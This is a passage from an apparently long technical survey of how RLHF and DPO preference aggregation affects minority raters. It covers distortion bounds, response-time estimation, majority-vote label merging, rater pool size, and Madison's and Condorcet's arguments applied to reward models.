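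Knowing which choices came from the same rater helps. Suppose a developer gives each rater the same Pell Grant comparison twice, with $\beta=10$. If all raters were alike and had a 41.5% chance of choosing the information, 17.2% of them would choose it both times. In the example, 25.8% do, because low-income raters almost always repeat their choice. The gap between the two percentages shows how much raters differ.

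Shirali's team uses this kind of excess to correct the DPO loss. They train a model on pairs of labels from the same person. The two labels can concern different prompts, so raters don't have to repeat a comparison. The correction is only approximate. In a simulation with three equally large groups, standard DPO favored compromise answers, while the corrected version favored those with the highest average utility.

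Under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer who knows the makeup of each panel can recover average utility exactly by using only the comparisons on which the whole panel agrees. The odds of a unanimous choice are the product of the members' individual odds, and multiplying those odds adds the members' utility differences. With panels of one low-income and four high-income raters, and again with $\beta=10$, most individual choices go against the information, but unanimous panels favor it by odds of $e^{10(1-0.4)}=e^6$, about 400 to one. However, only about one panel in 190 is unanimous, so the developer discards nearly all the labels.

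Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of DPO-like losses when there are more than three groups. Such a loss is guaranteed to recover the policy with the best average only if it ignores every comparison on which the groups disagree. They also tested unanimous labels on a language model, using three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To collect unanimous labels, a developer would have to know which groups exist and recruit raters from each of them.

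### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that raters choose by their own Bradley-Terry models, all with the same $\beta$. For a method $f$ that learns from $n$ raters, the distortion is

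$$\text{dist}(f)=\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility achieved by } f}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that some population would get only a fifth of the average utility it could have had.

On this scale, high-income users in the Pell Grant example value leaving the information out at 0.1 and including it at 0, while low-income users value leaving it out at 0 and including it at 1. The average is 0.08 without the information and 0.2 with it. If $\beta=10$ and the KL penalty has no effect, the pooled reward model leads to the worse answer, which leaves the information out, and the ratio is 0.2/0.08 = 2.5.

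The bounds depend on how strongly the logistic curve bends between indifference and the largest possible utility difference. Gölz and colleagues capture this in the quantity

$$c(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to 1 when choices are very noisy and close to $\beta/2$ when they are sharp. It is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope over that range.

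| Method | Distortion with no limit on KL divergence | Distortion with a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, or RLHF with a pooled reward model | More than $c(\beta)$ and at most $c(\beta)^2$; at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | For RLHF, can grow exponentially with $\beta$; no finite bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | $c(\beta)$ | $c(\beta)$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least $c(\beta)$ | At least $c(\beta)$ |

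Nash learning trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any allowed rival. At $\beta=1$, Nash learning has a distortion of 1.08. The upper bound for Borda count is 1.17, so it keeps at least 85% of the best possible average utility. At $\beta=10$, Nash learning's distortion is 5 and the upper bound for Borda count is 25. Borda count does much worse in the classic theory of voting, where voters make no errors and its distortion is unbounded.

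The lower bound for all methods comes from an example in which a small minority has a strong preference. Suppose $\beta=10$ and 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has about five times the average utility of any other, but a method given one comparison from each rater can only identify it by chance.

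If each rater makes several comparisons, a more elaborate method might use patterns in each rater's choices to find the special answer. Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound still applies to Borda count, Nash learning and any other rule that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every alternative.

A method can have high distortion because it favors a minority rather than neglects one. The exponential bound for RLHF comes from such a case. Suppose $\beta=10$ and nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one rater in 5,000 values B at 1 and A and C at 0. If C appears 25,000 times as often as A or B, almost all comparisons involving A or B are against C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because of the few raters who strongly prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than A.

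Now suppose the starting model almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps C rare. That leaves A and B, and training moves almost all the probability to B, although A's average utility is 500 times higher.

This construction is extreme. Distinguishing A's win rate against C from B's would take millions of comparisons, and the sampled answers differ greatly from the starting model's usual output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can get when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which is closer to common practice. They know only that the distortion in that case can be at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

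All these bounds hold as the number of raters goes to infinity. With a finite number of raters, sampling error adds to the loss, and recruiting more people from the same population reduces only that error. The bounds describe the worst population for each method, so a typical population may lose much less.

### What response times can add

Developers could ask raters how much they value each answer instead of which one they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores to such ratings by least squares recovers average utility. In the Pell Grant example, that would favor including the information. But raters would have to report their utilities honestly and use the scale in the same way.

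*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the time each rater takes to choose. Its method needs only one choice from each rater and no record of who made it. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, which is widely used in psychology to describe decisions between two options. In this model, a rater gathers evidence about the two answers over time. The running total drifts at a speed $v$, equal to the utility difference, with random fluctuations. The rater chooses one answer if the total reaches $b$ first and the other if it reaches $-b$ first. A more cautious rater has a higher threshold $b$.

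If a developer ignores the times, the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=2b$. The times contain the information about strength that sharp choices lose. A rater takes on average

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

units of time to decide. In the Pell Grant example with $\beta=10$, this is 5 units for low-income raters and about 23 for high-income raters, because strong preferences lead to quick decisions.

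With one choice per anonymous rater, a developer can't work out anyone's average time. Echenique and colleagues solve this with a weight $w_b(t)$ for each response time $t$. They write $z_i=1$ if rater $i$ chose the first answer and $z_i=-1$ otherwise, and estimate the average utility difference as

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,w_b(t_i)$$

The weight is constructed so that the expected value of $z_i\,w_b(t_i)$ equals the rater's utility difference, whatever that difference is. Very quick choices get a large weight, and very slow ones get almost none. Averaging over raters then gives the average utility difference, even though each term is a very noisy estimate.

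The formula requires the threshold $b$, which the team estimates from the quickest responses. They also extend the method to many answers, if each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features. With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1, below the limit for methods that use only one choice from each rater. The impossibility results still hold, because they concern choices without response times.

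In simulations, adding more data eventually stopped reducing the error of a standard Bradley-Terry fit, but it kept reducing the error of the response-time method. Echenique and colleagues also reanalyzed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They fitted each person's preferences separately, averaged the results, and tested how well each method recovered the direction of that average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the standard fit.

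Both methods were therefore close to the target, but the task had only two features and no text to evaluate. The target also came from Bradley-Terry fits to each person's choices, so people who chose carefully may appear to have stronger preferences than they do.

Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, though Echenique and colleagues argue that they would be almost free to record. A harder problem is the assumption that all raters share the same threshold. If thresholds vary, the estimate of $b$ approaches the lowest threshold in the pool, so the hastiest raters determine it for everyone. Developers could estimate separate thresholds for groups they can identify, but they would then again have to record some information about raters.

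Reading time also affects how long raters take to choose, especially when answers are long. The method can correct for a fixed delay before each decision, but the paper leaves delays that vary between raters to future work. People reading in a second language, for example, may take longer to choose even when they care strongly, and the method could then count their slow reading as indifference.

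## What changes when raters are added and the groups keep their shares

Suppose a developer goes from 40 raters to 4,000 with the same mix of views, so each group keeps its share of the comparisons. The fitted rewards then depend less on which individuals the developer hired, but they converge to the same ranking as before.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern of preferences as the earlier one about the refusal, but with five people ranking colors. Red, the favorite of two people, wins 7 comparisons, and blue, the favorite of the other three, wins 6. If a thousand people with the same ranking replace each of the five, the totals become 7,000 and 6,000, and red still comes first.

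### The target that a growing pool approaches

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive the general result. Let $\eta(u)$ be group $u$'s share of the comparisons, and $p_u(a,b)$ the fraction of that group's choices that favor answer $a$ over answer $b$. Their Lemma 3 states that minimizing the loss brings the reward model's predictions to

$$p^*(a,b)=\sum_{u}\eta(u)\,p_u(a,b)$$

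The formula contains each group's share and preferences but not the number of raters. If 20% of comparisons come from people who always choose B over A, and 80% from people who always choose A, the target is 80% for A whether there are ten raters or ten million.

The lemma assumes that the model can reproduce every win rate in the mix. A Bradley-Terry model often can't, as the example with the refusal showed, and then it matches only each answer's total wins. But those totals come from the same mix of groups, so the ranking still depends on the groups' shares.

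With two groups, it is easy to work out how far the target lies from what each group wants. If $j$ is the other group, then

$$p^*-p_u=(1-\eta(u))\,(p_j-p_u)$$

If a group supplies 20% of the comparisons, the target is 80% of the way from that group's preferences to the other group's. Hiring a hundred times as many raters in the same proportions doesn't change the target. Doubling the group's share to 40% moves the target closer to its preferences, to 60% of the way.

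Lemma 1 in the same paper turns this into a lower bound for reward models that add up weighted features of the text. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that the pooled fit approaches and $\phi_u$ the weights that would fit group $u$ alone. Then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

where $D$ is a cap on the size of the features and $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences stand out. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. Theorem 1 extends the argument to the tuned model. It gives a minimum for how much reward a group loses, by its own standard, compared with a model trained for that group alone. This minimum also rises as the group becomes more distinctive or its share falls.

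Chakraborty and colleagues call Theorem 1 an impossibility result because more data cannot remove the loss. The bounds apply to majorities too, but if two groups are equally distinctive, the minimum for a group with 80% of the comparisons is only a quarter of the minimum for a group with 20%. The bounds concern distances rather than rankings, so they can't show whether the answer a minority prefers ranks first or last.

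### What a small pool leaves to chance

With few raters, the result also depends on luck. Suppose 20% of a population prefers answer B to answer A and everyone else prefers A. A developer draws raters at random, and each compares the two answers once.

| Raters drawn | Nobody prefers B | Some prefer B, but A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | – | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 61% | 5.8% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.04% |

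In a pool of five, there is a one-in-three chance that B has no supporters and a chance of more than one in twenty that B's supporters outvote the rest. In a pool of 25, B almost certainly has some supporters, but they are almost certain to be outvoted. On average, B's supporters make 20% of the comparisons whatever the size of the pool, but their chance of deciding which answer ranks higher falls from one in five with a single rater to about one in 2,700 with 25.

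The occasional win in a small pool is poor protection, since chance can also exclude a group entirely and the developer may not notice. Still, these wins matter across many models. If a hundred developers each hired five raters, about six of their models would favor B, but probably none would if each hired 25.

Larger pools are more likely to include very small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population is missing from two-thirds of random pools of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, but from only 1% of pools of 460. When the group is present, the developer has ratings from it that they can use if they later fit groups separately, but the group still has about 1% of the weight in the pooled fit.

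The minority loses here because there are only two answers. When Borda count favors the minority's answer, as in the refusal example, a larger pool makes the minority's win more certain. Adding raters makes the outcome less random, whichever group it favors.

### Spending a larger labeling budget

"More raters" can describe several different changes to the data, and they don't all leave the target where it was.

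| What the developer adds | Effect on the target |
|---|---|
| More raters, each making one comparison | None; chance error shrinks |
| More labels per pair, with every label in the training data | None; the win rate on each pair becomes more precise |
| More labels per pair, merged into a majority label | Moves toward the majority as labels per pair increase |
| More comparisons per rater | None if all raters do equal work; otherwise moves toward those who do the most |

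Collecting several labels per pair instead of one can still change which answer wins a particular prompt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that Xiao and colleagues' guarantee that the fit respects majorities requires a single evaluator for each comparison. If the developer instead collects many labels per pair and keeps them all, the observed win rates approach the population's. In the example with the refusal, B then comes first almost every time, regardless of which raters judged each pair.

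Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyze the value of extra labels when labelers all judge by the same underlying standard and differ only through noise. Each of $n$ items gets $m$ labels. If the model of how people choose is correct and training uses every label, the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{nm}$, so five labels on each of 2,000 items give about the same error as one label on each of 10,000. The fitted model also stays calibrated, so its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each option.

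### How majority labels shrink a minority

If the developer merges the labels by vote before training, the number of raters does enter the target. A minority with share $s$ sets a label only when its members happen to outnumber the others among the $m$ people who judged that pair. For an odd $m$, the probability of this is

$$s_m=\sum_{k>m/2}\binom{m}{k}s^k(1-s)^{m-k}$$

Suppose 30% of raters prefer B to A and the rest prefer A.

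| Raters per pair | Labels that favor B | A's lead in fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 1.29 |
| 9 | 9.9% | 2.21 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 4.03 |

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the KL coefficient is 1, the second column also shows how often the tuned model gives B. With 25 raters per pair, the model almost never gives B, although 30% of raters prefer it. Keeping all 25 labels separate would have left B at 30%.

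Cheng and colleagues prove that merging has a similar effect on noisy labels. In their analysis, the scale of the fitted scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of people voting on each label, because a vote turns even a slight lean into a fairly reliable label. The fitted model then predicts how often a panel of $m$ people would choose an answer, which overstates how often one person would. If all labelers share one standard, the model becomes overconfident about an answer that is probably right, and otherwise about what the majority wants.

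Their results also give developers a reason to merge labels. If the model of how people choose is wrong, for example because some raters are more careful than others, extra separate labels eventually stop improving the estimated direction of the scores, while majority labels keep improving it slowly. A developer who worries mostly about careless raters may prefer to merge labels, which would remove minority preferences.

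Merging can also reverse a ranking. In the example with the refusal, 60% of raters prefer A to both B and the refusal, and everyone prefers B to the refusal. Suppose the developer has many similar prompts and draws a new panel for each pair. If a panel favors A over each other answer with probability $q$, A's two win rates add up to $2q$ and B's add up to $(1-q)+1$, so A overtakes B once $q$ exceeds two-thirds. With three raters per panel, $q$ is 64.8% and B still ranks first. With five, $q$ is 68.3% and A ranks first, with a total of 1.37 to B's 1.32. With very large panels, A beats both other answers every time.

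The majority's preference therefore prevails once the panels have five raters, although neither group's share has changed. If the comparisons include eight refusals instead of one, this takes panels of about 40 raters, because A then needs more than 90% of the labels against each rival.

Developers who want the fit to follow majorities could also reweight the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that a suitable reweighting can enforce both majority consistency and Pareto optimality. A would still win, so this would not help the minority here either.

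Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied the effect of merging real labels from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that crowdworkers labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Three raters labeled each post, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the majority labels. It correctly classified about 80% of the posts with unanimous labels, but only 58% of the disputed ones.

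Part of that gap is built in, because the majority label on a disputed post depends on which three people happened to judge it. The team also trained two models without merging the labels. One learned from the proportions of votes, so that a two-to-one split counted as 67% and 33%, and it did no better on disputed posts. The other had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and its accuracy on those posts was slightly lower, at 54.5%. In all three models, only about 30% of predictions on disputed posts matched a label from an outvoted rater.

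Keeping the votes separate did make the models less certain. On posts where raters had disagreed only about whether the text was hateful or offensive, average confidence in wrong predictions fell from 71% with majority labels to 65% with vote proportions and 50% with separate outputs. The model with separate outputs averaged all 106 of them to make each prediction, so it still combined the raters at the last step. Similarly, separate labels in a pooled reward model reduce the gap between two rewards without changing their order. But the study tested classifiers with three raters per post, and Muhumuza and colleagues present its relevance to reward models as a hypothesis.

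A majority label can also discard answers that most people would have accepted. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on locally contested topics. Three people judged each prompt and could accept any number of its three answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one of them. The answer in the third position was the single winner on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

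But the 79% figure is weak evidence about cultural differences. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that a less popular answer can still be acceptable, and a label that records only the winner omits this information.

### When a few raters do most of the work

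The share $\eta(u)$ counts comparisons, so a group's weight depends on both how many raters it has and how many comparisons each one makes. If each majority rater makes twice as many comparisons as each minority rater, a minority with 20% of the people supplies only 11% of the data. Within a group, each rater also counts in proportion to the number of comparisons they make.

The imbalance can be large. In Anthropic's early data collection, about 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced roughly 80% of the data. If they split that work evenly, each supplied 4% of all comparisons. Statisticians measure the effective size of such a sample as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here that is at most

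$$\frac{1}{20\times 0.04^2}\approx 31$$

however many other people did the remaining 20%. If a fifth of all the workers held a minority view, there would be a 7% chance that at most one of the 20 busiest held it. The minority would then supply only about 8% of the comparisons or less. Recruiting thousands of occasional raters to share the last fifth of the work would barely change this.

The most active raters can also gain influence deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors who understand how the fit combines labels can shape the outcome by choosing which comparisons to provide. A small organized group that submits many comparisons can outweigh a larger group that submits few, at least where the developer accepts feedback from anyone.

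A developer can correct for this by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its rater made, so that every rater counts equally. This requires rater identifiers in the training data. It also makes the estimates noisier, because a rater who made one comparison now counts as much as one who made a thousand.

### What experiments have varied

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect of shares directly. They had GPT-4 act as the raters, using two sets of instructions to produce groups with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on each of several mixtures of the two groups. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy on a test set with the same mix of groups as the training data.

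| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. Most of the loss of accuracy has already occurred at 2:1, where the minority still supplies a third of the comparisons. The theory predicts this for pairs on which the groups disagree, because the majority already decides the order at 2:1 and a larger majority only widens the gap.

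A developer who looks only at the weighted accuracy could easily miss the problem. Testing on a random held-out part of the data would give 68.9% at 10:1, slightly better than with equal groups. Predictions for the minority have become much worse, but the test set contains too few of them to lower the average.

The language models tuned with these rewards showed the same tendency. For each of three pairs of groups, GPT-4 compared the tuned model's answers with the untuned model's, judging them by the minority's preferences. The tuned model won 52% to 54% of the time when the groups were equal and 45% to 46% when the ratio was 10:1. Each test used only 50 prompts, so any one drop could be chance, but the win rate fell for all three pairs. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, which makes it harder to know whether human groups would behave similarly.

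In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the groups' preferences did not conflict. The majority, with 80% of the data, wanted positive movie reviews and was nearly indifferent to length. The other 20% wanted short reviews and was nearly indifferent to tone. Short, positive reviews would have suited both groups, but the tuned GPT-2 model wrote long, positive ones.

The pooled loss alone doesn't explain why the length preference vanished. When two reviews are equally positive, the majority chooses at random and the minority picks the shorter one, so the shorter review wins 60% of comparisons and should get a somewhat higher reward. Perhaps longer reviews had more room for positive words, and that outweighed the weaker preference for brevity.

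These experiments change the groups' shares, but Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the size of the rater pool in *PrefMoE*. They trained reward models for simulated robots on comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 crowdworkers, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. They then used each reward model to train a robot to run or hop, and measured its performance. As the pool grew, the robots' scores fell sharply when the reward model treated all raters alike. The scores stayed nearly the same with a mixture model, which combines four sets of reward scores and chooses their weights for each clip of movement. The two models were almost level with 10 raters, but with 100 the mixture model scored 84.3 and the other model 77.4.

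This shows that a larger pool can make a single reward model worse at its task. But the scores measure how well the robots move, not whether the reward model predicts a minority's choices. Yuan and colleagues also did not hold the groups' shares fixed. They say larger pools bring both more diverse preferences and more noise. In a separate test, the single model lost about 6.8 points for every additional 10% of labels they flipped at random, twice as many as the mixture model lost. Some of the decline in larger pools could therefore come from noise.

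Extra raters more clearly help models that learn about individuals than pooled models, which cannot use information about individual raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives an error bound for reward models that adapt to each user, and the bound depends on both the number of raters and the number of comparisons. In the paper's experiments, adapting helped more when there were more raters and when they disagreed more.

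No published experiment seems to have trained pooled reward models on rater pools of different sizes, kept each group's share the same, and measured accuracy for the minority. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) comes close, but it uses simulated labels and no reward model. It simulated 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and five labels for each of 500 items. The two groups had different true opinions on some items, and the more of these items there were, the less accurately a majority vote recovered the minority's opinions.

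If nobody makes mistakes, a majority vote of five random raters should side with the minority on about 5.8% of disputed items. Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, uses each rater's group to estimate a separate label for each group, and it recovers most of the minority's opinions. It is still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because some items get too few minority raters. With five labels per item, about a third of items get none. More labels per item would therefore help a method that uses raters' groups, but would make a majority vote side with the minority even less often.

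The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with simulated raters. A researcher could keep an 80–20 split, draw pools of 5, 50 and 500 raters many times each, and use the same number of comparisons for every pool. On pairs where only two answers compete and the groups disagree, accuracy for the minority should fall from about 6% toward zero as the pool grows. On pairs where the groups agree, it should hold steady or rise, because one unusual rater would matter less. Average accuracy over all pairs could rise or fall, so the researcher would need to report the two kinds of pairs separately.

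### Why errors average out and disagreement does not

Adding raters reduces the effect of random errors, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters choose between them at random. One answer's share of the wins will typically be about 5 points away from 50% with 100 raters, but only half a point away with 10,000. A minority's preference doesn't cancel like this, because its members lean the same way. If they make 20% of the comparisons, adding raters in the same proportions leaves their share at 20%.

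If each rater gives one label and B gets 20% of the choices, everyone may prefer A but err a fifth of the time, or a fifth of raters may firmly prefer B. Merging 25 labels into one gives A almost every time in both cases. This corrects errors in the first case but hides the preference of a fifth of the population in the second. Asking the same people twice can distinguish the two cases, as in the Pell Grant example.

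Raters often contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the highest harm score to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and the lowest to a reworded version of it.

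Ghafouri and colleagues find that such contradictions skew in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Excluding the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A larger pool would average out random contradictions, but adding raters of both kinds in the same proportions would leave this skew in place.

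It's less clear that the consistent raters are the ones to trust. Someone who considers nearly every prompt extremely harmful has little room on the scale to contradict themselves, so the scale may cause some of the correlation. The less consistent raters may also include people who really are more permissive, and filtering them out would then remove a minority view along with the errors. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

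Muhumuza and colleagues found evidence that at least some disagreement isn't due to carelessness. HateXplain's raters marked the words that led them to their label. Among pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or only offensive, 58% had marked sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some had marked exactly the same words. These raters had apparently read the post in the same way but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. With three raters per post, the study can't show whether those thresholds reflect a shared culture or personal judgment.

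With enough ratings from each person, a developer can estimate how much people differ. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for 1,394 PRISM raters by adjusting a pooled reward model's scores to each person's way of using the rating scale. Each rater's adjustment blends an estimate from their own ratings with the average over all raters. The weight on their own estimate is

$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

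where $\tau^2$ is how much raters really vary and $V$ is the error in estimating one rater from limited data. $V$ shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of ratings per person. If ten ratings give a weight of one half, 40 give 0.8 and 90 give 0.9. Recruiting more people would measure the average and $\tau^2$ more precisely, but it wouldn't improve the estimate of any one person nearly as much as more ratings from them would.

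These adjustments reduced the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.6%, so the differences between raters persist from one rating to the next. But raters differ mostly in how they use the scale. Raj proves that such an adjustment can't change which answer a rater is predicted to prefer, as long as a higher reward still means a higher rating for that person. Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained very little of the variation, so a developer could not have replaced the individual ratings with demographic data.

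The number of raters a developer needs depends on what they want to measure. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about 20 raters per item are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate of how polarized opinions are and which groups account for it, though some uncertainty remains no matter how many more are added. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many are needed to get repeatable results when evaluating AI systems. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked each rater's habits across items. The figures of 20 and 100 apply only if the developer keeps the labels separate, because merging them into a majority label would erase the disagreement the developer wants to measure.

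## Madison's argument for large republics, applied to rater pools

James Madison argued in *The Federalist 10* that a large republic protects its minorities better than a small one. The essay appeared in a New York newspaper on November 22, 1787, during the debate over whether to ratify the US Constitution, and it contradicted the traditional opinion that a free republic could survive only in a small territory. If Madison's argument carries over to reward models, developers could protect minorities by recruiting more raters.

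Madison was worried about factions, which he defined as groups of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He thought that no government could remove the causes of faction without abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so it could only control the effects. A minority faction is easier to control because the majority can vote it down. A majority faction wins the vote, and can lower its own members' taxes by shifting them onto the minority.

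Madison's remedy was a large republic. A small society contains few distinct interests, so one of them often has a majority. "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests," he wrote, which makes a majority less likely to share a motive for violating other people's rights. If a majority does share such a motive, its members are so numerous and spread out that they have trouble learning their own strength and acting together. He also expected a large republic to elect better representatives, since it has more good candidates for each seat.

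Of these mechanisms, only variety carries over well to a pooled reward model. Raters judge the answers themselves instead of electing representatives, much like the citizens of what Madison called a pure democracy, where he saw no cure for faction. A scattered majority of raters doesn't need to organize, either. If raters in Ohio and Kerala prefer the same answer, fitting the model adds up their choices even if they have never heard of each other. The difficulty of acting together therefore protects a minority only against deliberate schemes such as coordinated misreporting.

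A larger rater pool therefore helps minorities only if it is also more varied. Madison could assume that size would bring variety, because a larger republic took in more states with their own sects and trades. But a developer who hires ten times as many people through the same website may get the same proportion of each group, which would leave the reward model's ranking unchanged.

### A small model of variety

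Suppose several equal groups of raters compare two answers, and a minority too small to affect the result objects to one of them. Members of a group always agree with each other. On each prompt, each group favors the objectionable answer with probability $q$, independently of the other groups. With an odd number $m$ of groups, the chance that a majority favors that answer is

$$P_m=\sum_{k>m/2}\binom{m}{k}q^k(1-q)^{m-k}$$

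which is the formula for majority labels with groups in place of individual raters.

| Number of groups | Chance of a majority at $q=0.4$ | Chance of a majority at $q=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 51 | 7% | 93% |

At $q=0.4$, Madison's argument holds. Going from three groups to 51 cuts the objectionable answer's wins from about 35% of prompts to 7%, even though each group is as likely as before to prefer it. The number of raters doesn't affect these rates, so three groups of 10,000 people still give 35%, while 51 groups of one person each give 7%.

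At $q=0.6$, adding groups makes the minority worse off. More groups amplify any leaning the groups share, so variety protects the minority only if most groups usually side with it.

The groups also have to be similar in size. If one group makes 60% of the comparisons and 40 others make 1% each, the largest group decides every prompt, and the chance stays at 40% even with 41 groups.

The argument is also weaker for reward models because when most raters don't favor one of two answers, they favor the other. In a legislature, when no majority forms for a bill, the existing law stays in place. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students need a majority that wants the aid information. If each of the other groups supports including it with probability 0.4, going from three groups to 51 cuts the students' chance of getting it from 35% to 7%. Variety therefore blocks answers that few others want,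 whether those answers would harm the minority or help it.

With more than two answers, variety among raters can help a compromise win. Madison expected that a religious sect might come to dominate one part of the country, but that the variety of sects would protect the nation as a whole. Suppose users ask which religion to follow, and the reward model scores one answer promoting each religion and one neutral answer. All raters put their own religion's answer first and the neutral one second. With two religions, at 70% and 30% of the raters, the larger religion's win rates against the other two answers add up to 1.4, and the neutral answer's add up to 1.0, so the pooled reward model favors the majority's religion. With five equal religions, the neutral answer beats each of the others 80% of the time, for a total of 4.0. The religious answers total 2.2 each if raters split evenly between religions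 that aren't their own. The neutral answer now wins, which probably also suits people who belong to none of the five.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and groups that lean together

The same formula underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns votes on questions that have a right answer. If voters judge independently, then as their number grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty when each voter is right more than half the time, and zero when each is right less than half the time. With $q$ as each voter's chance of being wrong, the table gives the chance that the majority is wrong. At $q=0.4$, the majority in a group of 51 voters is wrong only 7% of the time.

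Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, cites the theorem as a reason why more raters usually provide stronger evidence, but notes doubts about whether this always holds. One limit is that many comparisons have no right answer, and in those cases a large pool outvotes people who have made no mistake.

Both arguments also assume that groups form their preferences independently. Real groups share news, schooling and the developer's instructions, so they tend to lean the same way on the same prompts. Suppose each group favors the objectionable answer with probability 0.2 on half of the prompts and 0.6 on the other half. The average is still 0.4, but a majority now favors the answer on 38% of prompts with three groups, 38% with 11, and 46% with 51. With even more groups, this approaches 50%, because a majority favors the answer on nearly every prompt in the second half. Adding groups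 now harms the minority, although the correlation between any two groups is only about 0.17.

This correlation also makes the pool less varied than it looks. If every pair of groups has correlation $\rho$, the fraction of groups that favor the answer varies from prompt to prompt as much as it would with

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent groups. In this example, 51 groups amount to about 5.5 independent ones, and no number of groups could amount to more than six. A developer who counts nationalities or age groups in a demographic table may therefore greatly overestimate the variety of the pool.

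### Who the raters are in larger pools

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) made an unusual effort to recruit widely. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. The team set up separate studies for 33 countries to stop countries with many crowdworkers from dominating. It also recruited samples in the UK and the US that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. But all the participants spoke English and came through one crowdwork platform, Prolific. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

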